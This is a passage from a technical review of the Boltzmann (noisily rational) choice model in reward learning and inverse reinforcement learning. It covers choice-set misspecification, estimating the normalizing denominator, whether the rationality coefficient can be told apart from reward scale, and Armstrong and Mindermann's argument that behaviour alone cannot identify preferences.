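The smooth gradient, the concave log-likelihood, the single parameter and the common format all make learning easier, but they aren't evidence about how people choose. Giving every choice a non-zero probability is realistic, because people make mistakes and a model that rules them out is wrong. But Thurstone's normal noise has the same advantage, and so does a model in which people occasionally answer at random.

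Much of the early evidence for the formula came from comparisons with methods that assumed perfect behaviour, including Ramachandran and Amir's tests on simulated agents and the comparison with maximum margin planning on the taxi data. These results show that allowing for mistakes helps, but not that the Boltzmann formula describes mistakes better than another model would. When researchers have tested it against a richer model of behaviour, it has sometimes performed worse, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments.

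Ghosal and colleagues defend the model more directly, arguing that it can approximate many systematic biases if researchers estimate β from the person's own behaviour. In their experiments, estimating β improved the learned reward even when people's errors did not follow the Boltzmann formula. However, they mainly compared this approach with the same formula at β = 1, so their results are better evidence for estimating β than for choosing the Boltzmann formula over other models.

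### The default in 2026

Researchers still commonly start from the formula. In work published in 2026, Zolnouri and Cayci use it to learn from comparisons of trajectories, and Horter and colleagues keep it while lowering β for answers that are probably biased. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it as one of two models of a person who is still learning, but they say it models her inability to optimize her reward and is not itself a model of learning or exploration.

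In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write that reward learning typically assumes a teacher who is "optimal or noisily optimal". They take the Boltzmann model of demonstrations and the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons from earlier work, but replace the single β with a separate coefficient for each feature of the task.

Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but paying no attention to how close it comes to another person. With a single high β, the robot would infer that she doesn't mind the cup passing close to people. If that single β were low, the robot would learn less from the whole demonstration, including the part about the laptop, where she was reliable. Separate coefficients can be high for the distance to the laptop and zero for the distance to the person.

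The robot uses an existing method to detect which features the person neglected. It discards what it had inferred about those features and asks her to compare trajectories that differ mainly in them. It tells her what to focus on, and sets the coefficients for the other features to zero when it interprets her answer.

In simulation, starting from the corrected estimate beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated teachers followed the modified Boltzmann formula, so this result doesn't test whether people follow it. In Merker and colleagues' study with real users, the corrected estimate and the explanations each led to more accurate rewards.

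## Which alternatives should the model assume the person had?

A choice shows what someone wants only in relation to what else they could have done. The Boltzmann formula includes these alternatives in its denominator, the partition function. For a demonstration, the researcher usually has to guess what the alternatives were.

A wrong guess about the alternatives can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a flood closes the river path and the back streets one morning, and the cyclist takes the main road. Her only alternative was a ring road, which is noisier and faster than the main road and is worth −1 under the quiet hypothesis and 3 under the speed hypothesis. At β = 1, an app that includes only these two open roads in the denominator raises the probability of the quiet hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.73, but it would lower it to 0.12 if it assumed her alternatives were the river path and the back streets.

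### How extra options change the answer

The probability of a choice depends on the number of options as well as their quality. Suppose one trajectory returns 2 and a thousand others return 0. At β = 1, the good trajectory contributes e², or about 7.4, to the denominator and the others contribute 1 each, so the good one has a probability of about 0.007. Raising that to one half requires e^(2β) = 1,000, so β must be about 3.45.

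A β estimated for one choice set therefore does not carry over to another. If the same person chose between the good trajectory and one of the bad ones, a β of 3.45 would predict that she picks the good one 99.9% of the time. Someone who picks the better of two such options 88% of the time has a β of 1, which predicts that she would almost never pick the good trajectory from among a thousand bad ones.

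A demonstration can be informative even when the model gives it a low probability, because Bayes' rule compares its probabilities under different rewards. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the person is indifferent between all 1,001 trajectories. Seeing her pick the good one at β = 1 then multiplies the odds against indifference by 7.3, compared with 1.8 if there were only one bad alternative.

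Extra options can also weaken the evidence. In the table, the app starts from even odds with β = 1 and adds a fourth route to the usual three. Each result is what it infers when the cyclist takes the river path.

| Extra route | Reward if she likes quiet | Reward if she likes speed | Probability that she likes quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.88 |
| Canal path | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Ring road | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |

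The canal path would appeal to somebody who likes quiet, so including it makes the river ride less probable mainly under the quiet hypothesis. Passing over the ring road counts against the speed hypothesis, because that route would appeal to somebody who likes speed. An app that wrongly includes a route can therefore be too confident or not confident enough.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

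*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet, which had more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They sorted such errors into five classes and tested each on four 20-by-20 grids. Every square held some amount of lava, and the goal was in one corner. A trajectory's reward depended on how much lava it crossed, how many steps it took and whether it reached the goal. The robot knew the weight on reaching the goal and had to infer the weights on lava and steps.

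For each grid, Freedman and colleagues listed the trajectories that would be best under at least one possible reward function. They drew random pairs of choice sets from this list, 24 per class. One set in each pair held the options a simulated person had, and the other held the options the robot assumed she had. The person always showed the best trajectory in her own set. The robot then applied the Boltzmann formula twice, once with her real set and once with the assumed one.

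The table shows how assuming the wrong set of alternatives typically affects the robot's confidence. It also gives the average regret, which is the true return the robot lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one. Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes produces better behaviour.

| Class | The robot's assumed set | Who has the best option? | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
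|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Both | Too high | 0.040 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacks | Both | Too low | −0.040 |
| A3 | Does both | Both | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacks | Robot's set only | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | Robot's set only | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The B3 average comes from a few cases with very high regret, and the worst pair, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of it.

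Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that if every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, and the person would show the same trajectory from either set, the expected regret is zero. Because the demonstration is the same in both cases, the robot's loss from assuming set X when Y is real equals its gain from assuming Y when X is real.

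But the errors don't cancel when designers always err in the same direction. The theorem also doesn't cover anyone who misses the best option, as the shopper did.

B3 is the worst class because it is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. The cyclist's ride during the flood is an example. In one of the grids, the person had two long trajectories through lava and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other one and included shorter trajectories with less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted lava and long journeys. In B2, the person's choice can't be the worst in the robot's set if her options differed in value, because that set also includes the worse option she rejected.

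In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random sets with a plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only trajectories that end at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "finish". The robot's set had one more trajectory, which avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person showed a long trajectory that crossed lava. Wrongly including the extra trajectory led to an entropy change of −0.614, meaning that the robot was less certain than it would have been with the right set, and a regret of 0.666.

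### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest leaning towards a large choice set, which makes it less likely that the person's choice is the worst one in it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend leaning towards a small set.

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be unable to make it do what she wants. Suppose she wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the best she can manage spills three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes she could have shown anything from a full cup to an empty one will infer, at any β above zero, that she prefers spilling. If it compared her demonstration only with the others she could have produced, which spill even more, it would infer that she wants the cup upright.

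Jonnavittula and Losey analyse the case where β goes to infinity. The robot then keeps a reward function only if the demonstration is the best option in the assumed set, so adding options can only rule out reward functions. Too large a set makes the robot overconfident, and at worst certain of the wrong reward, while too small a set makes it underconfident. If the set contains only the demonstration, every reward function explains it equally well and the robot learns nothing.

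Freedman and colleagues found the reverse pattern for confidence, and the table of extra routes shows how both findings can be right. At a finite β, an option like the canal path weakens the evidence for the true reward, and an option like the ring road strengthens it. If the canal path were even slightly worse than the river path, its effect would vanish as β grew, leaving only the strengthening effect that Jonnavittula and Losey describe. But Jonnavittula and Losey also found overconfidence from large sets in simulations with imperfect people, so whether confidence rises or falls depends on both β and which options the robot wrongly includes.

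The two recommendations also conflict less than they seem to. If a robot considers only things the person could have done, and she showed the best of them, its error belongs to class A1, which had an average regret of 0.04 in the grid experiments. If it assumes she could have shown anything, its error belongs to class B2, which had an average regret of 0.228. The large losses came from leaving out her real options while including better ones she didn't have. These averages come from random sets in small grids, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that overestimating what people can do is the more dangerous mistake.

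A robot still has to find out what the person can do. Waiting for her to show the full range takes too long, because she is trying to show good trajectories. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she has two options whose rewards differ by one point and a β of 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small random deviations, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often.

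They tested it with ten students on three tasks in which the controls made the desired motion impossible to demonstrate. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Assuming that every trajectory was possible taught the robot to copy the students' failures. The method recovered more accurate rewards than that approach, and it also beat a version that used only random deviations. But these tasks all had the problem that the method is meant to solve. If a student had wanted the cup slightly tilted, comparing her demonstration with alternatives that tilted it further would have taught the robot to hold it upright.

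### Too many similar trajectories

Even a correct choice set distorts the model's predictions when it contains many near-copies of the same option, as with the red bus and the blue bus. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) argues that this is normal for a robot arm, because any motion has countless slight variations. A motion that squeezes between two obstacles has fewer variations than one through open space, so the Boltzmann formula predicts that people will favour open space even if they don't care which route the arm takes.

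Inference goes wrong for the same reason. If a demonstration has many close neighbours, any reward function that favours it also favours them, so they add to the denominator, as the canal path did, and the robot learns too little from the demonstration. It learns too much from a demonstration with few neighbours.

Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

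$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\,r(\xi))}{\int s(\xi,\xi')\,d\xi'}, \qquad s(\xi,\xi') \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f(\xi)-f(\xi')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here f(ξ) is the list of ξ's features, and the similarity s falls towards zero as two trajectories' features move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close the features must be for the trajectories to count as similar. Suppose one trajectory passes an obstacle on the left and three nearly identical ones pass it on the right, all equally good. The left one has a crowding of 1 and those on the right have a crowding of 3 each, so LESS gives the left one a probability of 1/2, while the Boltzmann formula gives it 1/4.

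Bobu and colleagues tested this example on people online. In a control group of 40, who had one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw two extra paths on the right. If the control group's preference carried over, the Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% did.

A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS one. The evidence is modest, because the 41% is only 15 of 37 people, each making a single choice, and the test treated the control group's 47.5% as exact. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

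In simulations, each model gave more accurate reward estimates when the simulated people followed that model. This confirms that the difference between the models matters for inference, but only the online study provides evidence about which model describes real people.

Bobu and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. The researchers couldn't list every possible trajectory, so they drew random samples of 10 to 1,000 and checked how much the inferred reward changed from one sample to another. In a task where people kept a mug away from a laptop, the rewards inferred with LESS were more consistent for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but there was no difference with 300 or more.

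When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. Their explanation is that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann inference, so it keeps producing the same answer. That answer could be wrong, and the experiment can't show which method was more accurate because nobody knew the true rewards. LESS also needs someone to choose the features used to measure how similar two trajectories are.

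### Computing the denominator

A researcher who has settled on a choice set still has to sum over all the options in it to compute the probability of any one choice. The junction-by-junction method for the taxi data gives the exact sum when there are few enough states to list. A robot arm's joint angles and velocities are continuous, so the researcher has to round them to a grid before using this method. With 20 values for each angle and each velocity, an arm with two joints has 160,000 states and an arm with three has 64 million.

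Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, found the exact method intractable for simulated arms with more than two joints. Even with two joints, rounding made the learned rewards less accurate.

They avoid the sum with the Laplace approximation, which looks only at the shape of the reward around the demonstration. Write u for the list of d numbers that describe the demonstrated actions, g for the gradient of the return at u, and H for its matrix of second derivatives. Close to u, the return of a nearby list of actions ũ is about

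$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u-u)^{\top} g + \tfrac12 (\tilde u-u)^{\top} H (\tilde u-u)$$

The exponential of this is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. At β = 1, the log-likelihood becomes

$$\ln P(u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^{\top}H^{-1}g + \tfrac12 \ln\lvert -H\rvert - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Near a peak, the first term is negative unless the slope is zero, and the second term is larger when the peak is sharper. The method therefore searches for a reward function with a sharp peak at the demonstration.

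The approximation ignores every peak except the one the demonstration sits on. Suppose that peak has a reward of 1 and another peak of the same shape has a reward of 3. The true denominator is then 1 + e² ≈ 8.4 times the approximate one, so the method overstates the demonstration's probability by a factor of 8.4. In effect, it assumes that the person chose only among small variations on what she did.

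Comparing a demonstration only with small variations on it can be an advantage. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. In their navigation test, their method learned the right behaviour from such examples, while maximum-entropy IRL did not, however many it received. But when the driver did consider other routes, the method ignores the information that she rejected them. It also needs rewards that vary smoothly, and its formula breaks down if a candidate reward function puts the demonstration near a local minimum instead of a local maximum.

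#### Sampling

Another approach is to estimate the denominator from a sample. If a computer draws M trajectories from some distribution q, then

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(\beta\,r(\xi_j))}{q(\xi_j)}$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others, so the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In the example with one good trajectory and a thousand bad ones, the true denominator at β = 3.45 is about 2,000, and half of it comes from the good trajectory. A uniform sample of 100 misses that trajectory about 90% of the time and gives an estimate of about 1,000. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is about 11,000.

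The ideal sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(β × reward), but the algorithm is still trying to learn the reward. So *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) improves the sampler and its estimate of the reward together.

1. The robot tries out its current way of acting and records the trajectories.
2. The algorithm uses all the trajectories so far to estimate the denominator, and adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations more probable.
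3. The robot adjusts its way of acting to earn more of the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

When a batch has few samples, the algorithm has to include demonstrations in it. Otherwise it can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, because no sampled trajectory is close enough to them to raise the estimated denominator as well. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened in practice. They also warn against dropping the division by q, as some earlier methods did, because the estimate then stays wrong no matter how large the sample is. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes a version of the correction that treats the samples as an equal mixture of demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

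On a real robot, guided cost learning placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. At pouring almonds into a cup, guided cost learning succeeded 85% of the time and the earlier method 10%. When the researchers kept only the learned reward and trained the robot from scratch for a new cup position, success fell to 34%. The reward was reliable only near the trajectories that the algorithm had sampled. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and also estimates the denominator by importance sampling.

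#### Leaving the denominator out

Some robotics methods drop the denominator or replace it with its largest term. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) compares these shortcuts with sampling. Dropping the denominator does no harm if it is the same under every candidate reward, but that is rare in practice. It is the same for the cyclist's original three routes because the speed hypothesis only reverses the rewards.

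In their example, a robot must infer whether someone wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. Their reward function gives each angle a reward between −12.9 and −5 under the horizontal hypothesis, and between −1.6 and 0 under the vertical one. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontally, the exact formula gives the horizontal hypothesis a probability of 0.95, at β = 1 and with even prior odds. Without the denominator, the probability is 0.03, because every angle has a higher reward under the vertical hypothesis.

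Using only the largest term gives 0.83. This shortcut compares the demonstration with the best possible one but ignores how many others are nearly as good. Hoegerman and Losey show that it works well when β is high, because the best trajectory then dominates the sum. At low β, sampling is more accurate, because the many mediocre trajectories contribute much of the sum and a random sample represents them well.

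One proposal is to use double Metropolis-Hastings, a statistical method that avoids estimating the denominator. It explores possible reward functions by repeatedly proposing a small change to the current one. For each proposal, it generates an imaginary demonstration from the Boltzmann formula under the new reward function. It then compares how well the current function explains the real demonstration and the new function explains the imaginary one with how well they would do if swapped. This comparison is a ratio, and each function's denominator appears once on the top and once on the bottom, so both cancel.

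The remaining error comes from generating the imaginary demonstration by random search, which would be exact only if it ran forever. When there are several real demonstrations, the published algorithm also reuses one imaginary demonstration for all of them, while an exact method would generate a new one for each.

Hoegerman and Losey tested the four approaches on simulated people in three tasks, such as pushing a box and closing a door. The new method gave the most accurate rewards and dropping the denominator gave the least accurate, whether the simulated people were noisy (β = 5) or consistent (β = 25). These people followed the Boltzmann formula, so the simulations test the computation but not the model of behaviour. The new method also did best when ten real people corrected a robot arm by hand, provided that it accounted for each correction building on the last.

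### Why comparisons are easier

If a researcher shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set is that pair, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what else the person could have done. The denominator has only two terms, so it is easy to compute exactly. A given difference in reward also implies the same choice probability in every pair, so the number of unseen alternatives doesn't affect β.

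However, a choice between two options can provide at most one bit of information, while a demonstration picked from 1,001 trajectories could in principle provide nearly ten. The assumed choice set can also be wrong. An annotator who reads only the first of two chatbot answers is like the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, and a system that assumes she compared both will misinterpret her choice.

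## What does the rationality coefficient measure, and can it be separated from reward scale?

Researchers usually describe β as a measure of how reliably people act on their preferences. But they cannot infer β from choices alone, however many they observe, because someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can behave exactly like someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

### Why choices depend only on β times reward

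The Boltzmann formula uses β only as a multiplier of reward. For any positive number k, we can multiply every reward by k and divide β by k without changing any exponent:

$$\frac{\exp\big(\tfrac{\beta}{k}\cdot k\,r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(\tfrac{\beta}{k}\cdot k\,r(c')\big)}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r(c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\,r(c'))}$$

When k = 2, doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A cyclist whose routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1 takes each route with the same probability as one whose routes have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 at β = 0.5.

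Unlimited data on a person's choices would determine the product of the rationality coefficient β and the reward r for every option, apart from a constant added to all of them, because the log odds of choosing a over b are β(r(a) − r(b)).

The same trade-off exists when the cyclist chooses one turn at a time, because returns and optimal Q-values also grow by the factor k. Soft Q-values do too, since dividing β by k multiplies their entropy bonus by k. Ghosal and colleagues' soft value omits the 1/β, so it doesn't scale this way, and merely measuring reward in different units could change the predicted behaviour.

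β therefore has units of one over reward. If a point is worth ten minutes of riding, a β of 1 per point is the same as 0.1 per minute or 6 per hour. The statement "β = 1" means nothing until somebody fixes the reward scale, and we can't compare values of β from two studies that score their tasks differently. We can compare error rates in particular choices, because these depend on β times a difference in reward.

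### When does the scale matter?

A system that only has to find the best plan doesn't need the reward scale, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best plan the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) builds on a result by Skalse and colleagues about people who compare whole trajectories and can see everything that happens in them. The paper explains that if these people follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to an additive constant, and therefore the best behaviour. If β is unknown, the returns are also uncertain by a positive factor, but the best behaviour is still the same.

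The scale matters when someone adds the learned reward to another quantity, such as a cost in money or another person's reward. Suppose a couple wants an app to choose one route for them both. She prefers the river path by one point and he prefers the main road by one point, but her β is 2 and his is 1. An app that assumes β = 1 for both will learn a gap of 2 points for her and 1 point for him. It will choose the river path because her choices are more consistent, even though they care equally. In language-model training, the scale of the learned reward also affects how strongly a given KL coefficient keeps the model close to the reference model.

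### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest convention is to set β to 1 or leave it out, and the learned reward is then βr rather than r. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts with a general noise scale and then sets it to 1 "for simplicity".

A researcher can instead fix the size of the reward function, for example by requiring the squares of its weights to add up to one. An upper limit on the weights isn't enough to determine β. If the data imply that β times the length of the weight vector is 3, and the length can be at most 1, then β must be at least 3, but it could also be 30 with weights a tenth as large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known limit on the weights, but it also assumes a known β, which fixes the scale.

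Another option is to fix the weight of one feature, such as minus one point for each minute in traffic. The other weights then show how many minutes in traffic the cyclist would accept to avoid a hill. Economists do the same with price when they divide every fitted weight by its weight, which cancels β and gives the amount of money a person would pay for each feature. This method fails if the person doesn't care about the chosen feature. It also makes β depend on how much they care about it, so a cyclist who hates traffic would get a higher β than one who barely minds it, even if both were equally careful.

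Researchers can also observe choices for which they know the reward, because they pay people or teach them the rules of a game. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most real tasks offer no such calibration. Even where it is possible, applying the result to another task requires assuming that the person is equally reliable in both. If the cyclist has a β of 0.1 per euro in a paid game, we need this assumption to express the value of her routes in euros.

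Setting the highest score to 1 in a Plackett-Luce model removes the constant that we could add to every reward, but it does not fix the reward scale. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019) use this normalisation in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, which studies an algorithm that draws up a shortlist for a user. The user picks each option with probability proportional to its score, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes no probability. Because a score is the exponential of a reward, this multiplication is the same as adding a constant to every reward.

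The supplementary material of *Preselection Bandits* (2020), a revised version of the paper, refers to a "degree of preciseness", γ. If γ is an exponent on the scores, it has the same role as β and brings back the trade-off. Scores of 1 and 0.5 at γ = 2 would then give odds of 4 to 1, and so would scores of 1 and 0.25 at γ = 1. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the claim that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward.

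### What can choices still reveal about β?

If two people share a reward function, their choice probabilities determine the ratio of their coefficients. For any two options that differ in reward, the log odds of choosing one over the other are β₁ times the reward difference for the first person and β₂ times that difference for the second, so the ratio of their log odds is β₁/β₂.

This ratio must be the same for every pair, so we can test whether two people could share a reward function. In the table, Ann and Ben both value the three routes at 2, 1 and 0, with β = 2 for Ann and β = 1 for Ben. Cara minds the main road less than they do.

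| Preference | Ann | Ben | Ann's log odds ÷ Ben's | Cara | Ann's log odds ÷ Cara's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River path over back streets | 0.881 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Back streets over main road | 0.881 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.622 | 4 |
| River path over main road | 0.982 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.818 | 2.7 |

If the formula is right, Ann and Cara must want different things, because no single ratio of coefficients can explain the difference between them. Ann and Ben could want the same things and differ only in reliability.

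In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a statistical test along these lines for the multinomial logit. An analyst fits one model to two groups, using the same weights for both but letting the ratio of their scales vary, and compares its fit with that of a separate model for each group. If the shared model fits about as well, the analyst can then test whether the ratio is 1. An analyst who skips this test and compares the groups' fitted weights directly can mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in taste. Economists have also used relative scales to combine people's real purchases with their answers to hypothetical questions.

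Passing the test doesn't prove that Ann is more careful than Ben. She might feel twice as strongly about every route and be just as careless as he is. The ratio measures their relative reliability only if their rewards have the same scale as well as the same proportions.

That assumption is easier to defend when the same person gives two kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. Her reward function is presumably the same for both, so the ratio of the two β values measures how much more reliable one kind is, if the researcher has the right choice set for each. Setting β to 1 for comparisons alone is a harmless convention, but also setting it to 1 for demonstrations assumes that she is equally reliable in both, which the data could contradict.

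Each additional source of feedback adds one more ratio that data can determine, if it includes enough choices. Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. If each comparison has only one answer, the answers can't determine that many coefficients. The best fit would make β enormous wherever the answer agreed with the learned reward and zero wherever it didn't. Information about reliability then has to come from somewhere else, such as the language model that Horter and colleagues use.

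### What could a low β mean?

Even with the reward scale fixed, researchers disagree about what β describes. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a measure of how good an optimizer the person is, while Kaufmann and colleagues say it reflects the labeller's precision. In Jeon and colleagues' satisficing argument, β falls as the person becomes willing to accept a larger average loss. The table lists six explanations for choices that look noisy and what we would expect to see if each were correct.

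| Explanation | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| She misperceives the options | Clearer or longer displays help, but higher pay does little |
| She lacks skill | Practice helps, including on similar tasks |
| She makes little effort | Higher pay and rest help |
| The question is hard | Different people make errors on the same questions |
| She is nearly indifferent | A small payment for one option settles the choice |
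| The reward model lacks a feature that matters to her | She repeats her own answers, and adding the feature makes them predictable |

Near-indifference and carelessness are easy to confuse because both lead to choices close to 50–50. A cyclist who picks the river path over the back streets 55% of the time might value it at 2 euros more and have a β of 0.1 per euro, or value it at 0.20 euros more and have a β of 1 per euro. If we offered her 2 euros to take the back streets, she would take the river path 50% of the time in the first case, where she is careless, and 14% of the time in the second, where she is nearly indifferent. If we varied the payment, the amount her log odds changed per euro would give β, and the payment at which she chose both routes equally often would give the difference in value.

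This method assumes that payment doesn't change how hard she tries. In Dean and Neligh's experiment with red and blue balls, the implied β fell by a factor of about 12 as the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 to 95 points. It would have fallen by a factor of 19 if the students had been unable to improve their accuracy for a larger reward, and not at all if β had been a fixed property of each student. The result is closer to a limit on ability than to a constant β.

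Disagreement between people can also look like noise. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on instruction-following language models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every question were equally hard and all labellers shared a reward function, this would mean each chose the better answer about 84% of the time. But the same agreement rate would occur if every labeller were perfectly consistent and 84% of them preferred one answer while the rest preferred the other.

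Asking the same labeller the same question twice would help to distinguish these explanations. She would give the same answer both times in only 72.6% of cases if the errors were random, but in every case if labellers had stable differences in taste. However, she might repeat her first answer because she remembers it. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, so being asked the first time could influence her second answer.

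Missing features are a particular problem for language models, which typically turn each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it, so two answers with the same list must get the same reward. In an example from Dong and colleagues, annotators prefer one answer to another two-thirds of the time, but a model that has only one of the two relevant features must predict an even split. The annotators appear undecided because the model lacks the feature they are responding to.

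Adding features doesn't always remove the apparent noise. In the same example, annotators prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. No reward function can fit this cycle, because the differences in reward around it must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, as though everyone had chosen at random. Yet three consistent annotators would produce this cycle if one ranked the answers 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. On three real data sets, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate detail.

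### Can behaviour separate what people want from how they pursue it?

All these tests assume that people at least tend to choose what they want, but the algebra does not require this. If we allow k to be −1, a cyclist with rewards of −2, −1 and 0 at β = −1 has the same choice probabilities as one with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1. The first cyclist dislikes the river path most but chooses it most often. Unlike a positive change of scale, this change of sign changes which route a helpful app should recommend. Requiring β to be non-negative rules out the first cyclist, but no record of rides could justify that requirement.

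The problem goes beyond the Boltzmann formula. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any reward function with a suitable planner, even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two familiar kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Rescaling a reward function is harmless, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments can resolve other uncertainties. But more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy a system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. For instance, if two routes can each be worth anything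 from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2 points, and a system that tosses a coin to choose between them can still lose 1 point on average.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program can produce the person's behaviour with a short extra step, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

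- The person wants nothing and behaves as she does automatically.
- She wants only to take, at each moment, the action she takes, and she does this perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and she fails perfectly.

The ordinary Boltzmann formula excludes the first explanation, because under it someone with no preferences would choose uniformly. But if we add a default distribution for habit, we can fit the observed choices by setting that distribution equal to their frequencies and giving every option a reward of zero.

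A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument that the program must be longer is qualitative, and they present this part of the result as a conjecture.

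The case in which both signs flip has firmer support. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse its reward function, and have the planner reverse the function again before acting. This adds only a few instructions to the program, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

### Replies to the result

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations such as negation briefly. Designing a language around the right answer would also require already knowing that answer. They argue that other measures of simplicity, including a program's running time, don't solve the problem either.

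People infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree, which might seem to count against Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a plausible preference or a reasonable way to pursue it. On this view, their result is a reason to state such assumptions openly rather than give up on learning preferences.

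The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one such assumption, although Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong. They see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to a person's systematic errors. The payment test also relies on a normative assumption, that the cyclist wants money and tends to act on that wish.

Asking people what they want, or how rational they think they are, provides evidence beyond their ordinary choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which such judgements varied with culture and question order, so a researcher would still have to decide which answers to trust.

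They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and has to call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. If she wants to win money, she has probably worked out from the cards that her hand is likely to be better. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has probably judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action through different calculations. We could read a computer program's code to see which calculation it performs, if we knew what its variables stood for. With a person, we would have to know what the corresponding brain activity represents.

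## What happens when the rule is fitted to human and animal learning?

Psychologists and neuroscientists often fit the Boltzmann formula to choices in experiments where they set the rewards, usually in money or points. This fixes the reward scale, so they can estimate β. But the people and animals in these experiments don't know the rewards when they start, so the researchers also have to model how their subjects learn them.

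### The standard model

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the usual model with the example of someone who repeatedly picks one of two slot machines. One machine pays out on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and a win is worth 1. She starts by valuing both machines at zero. Each time she plays machine k and receives a reward r, she updates the machine's value Q(k):

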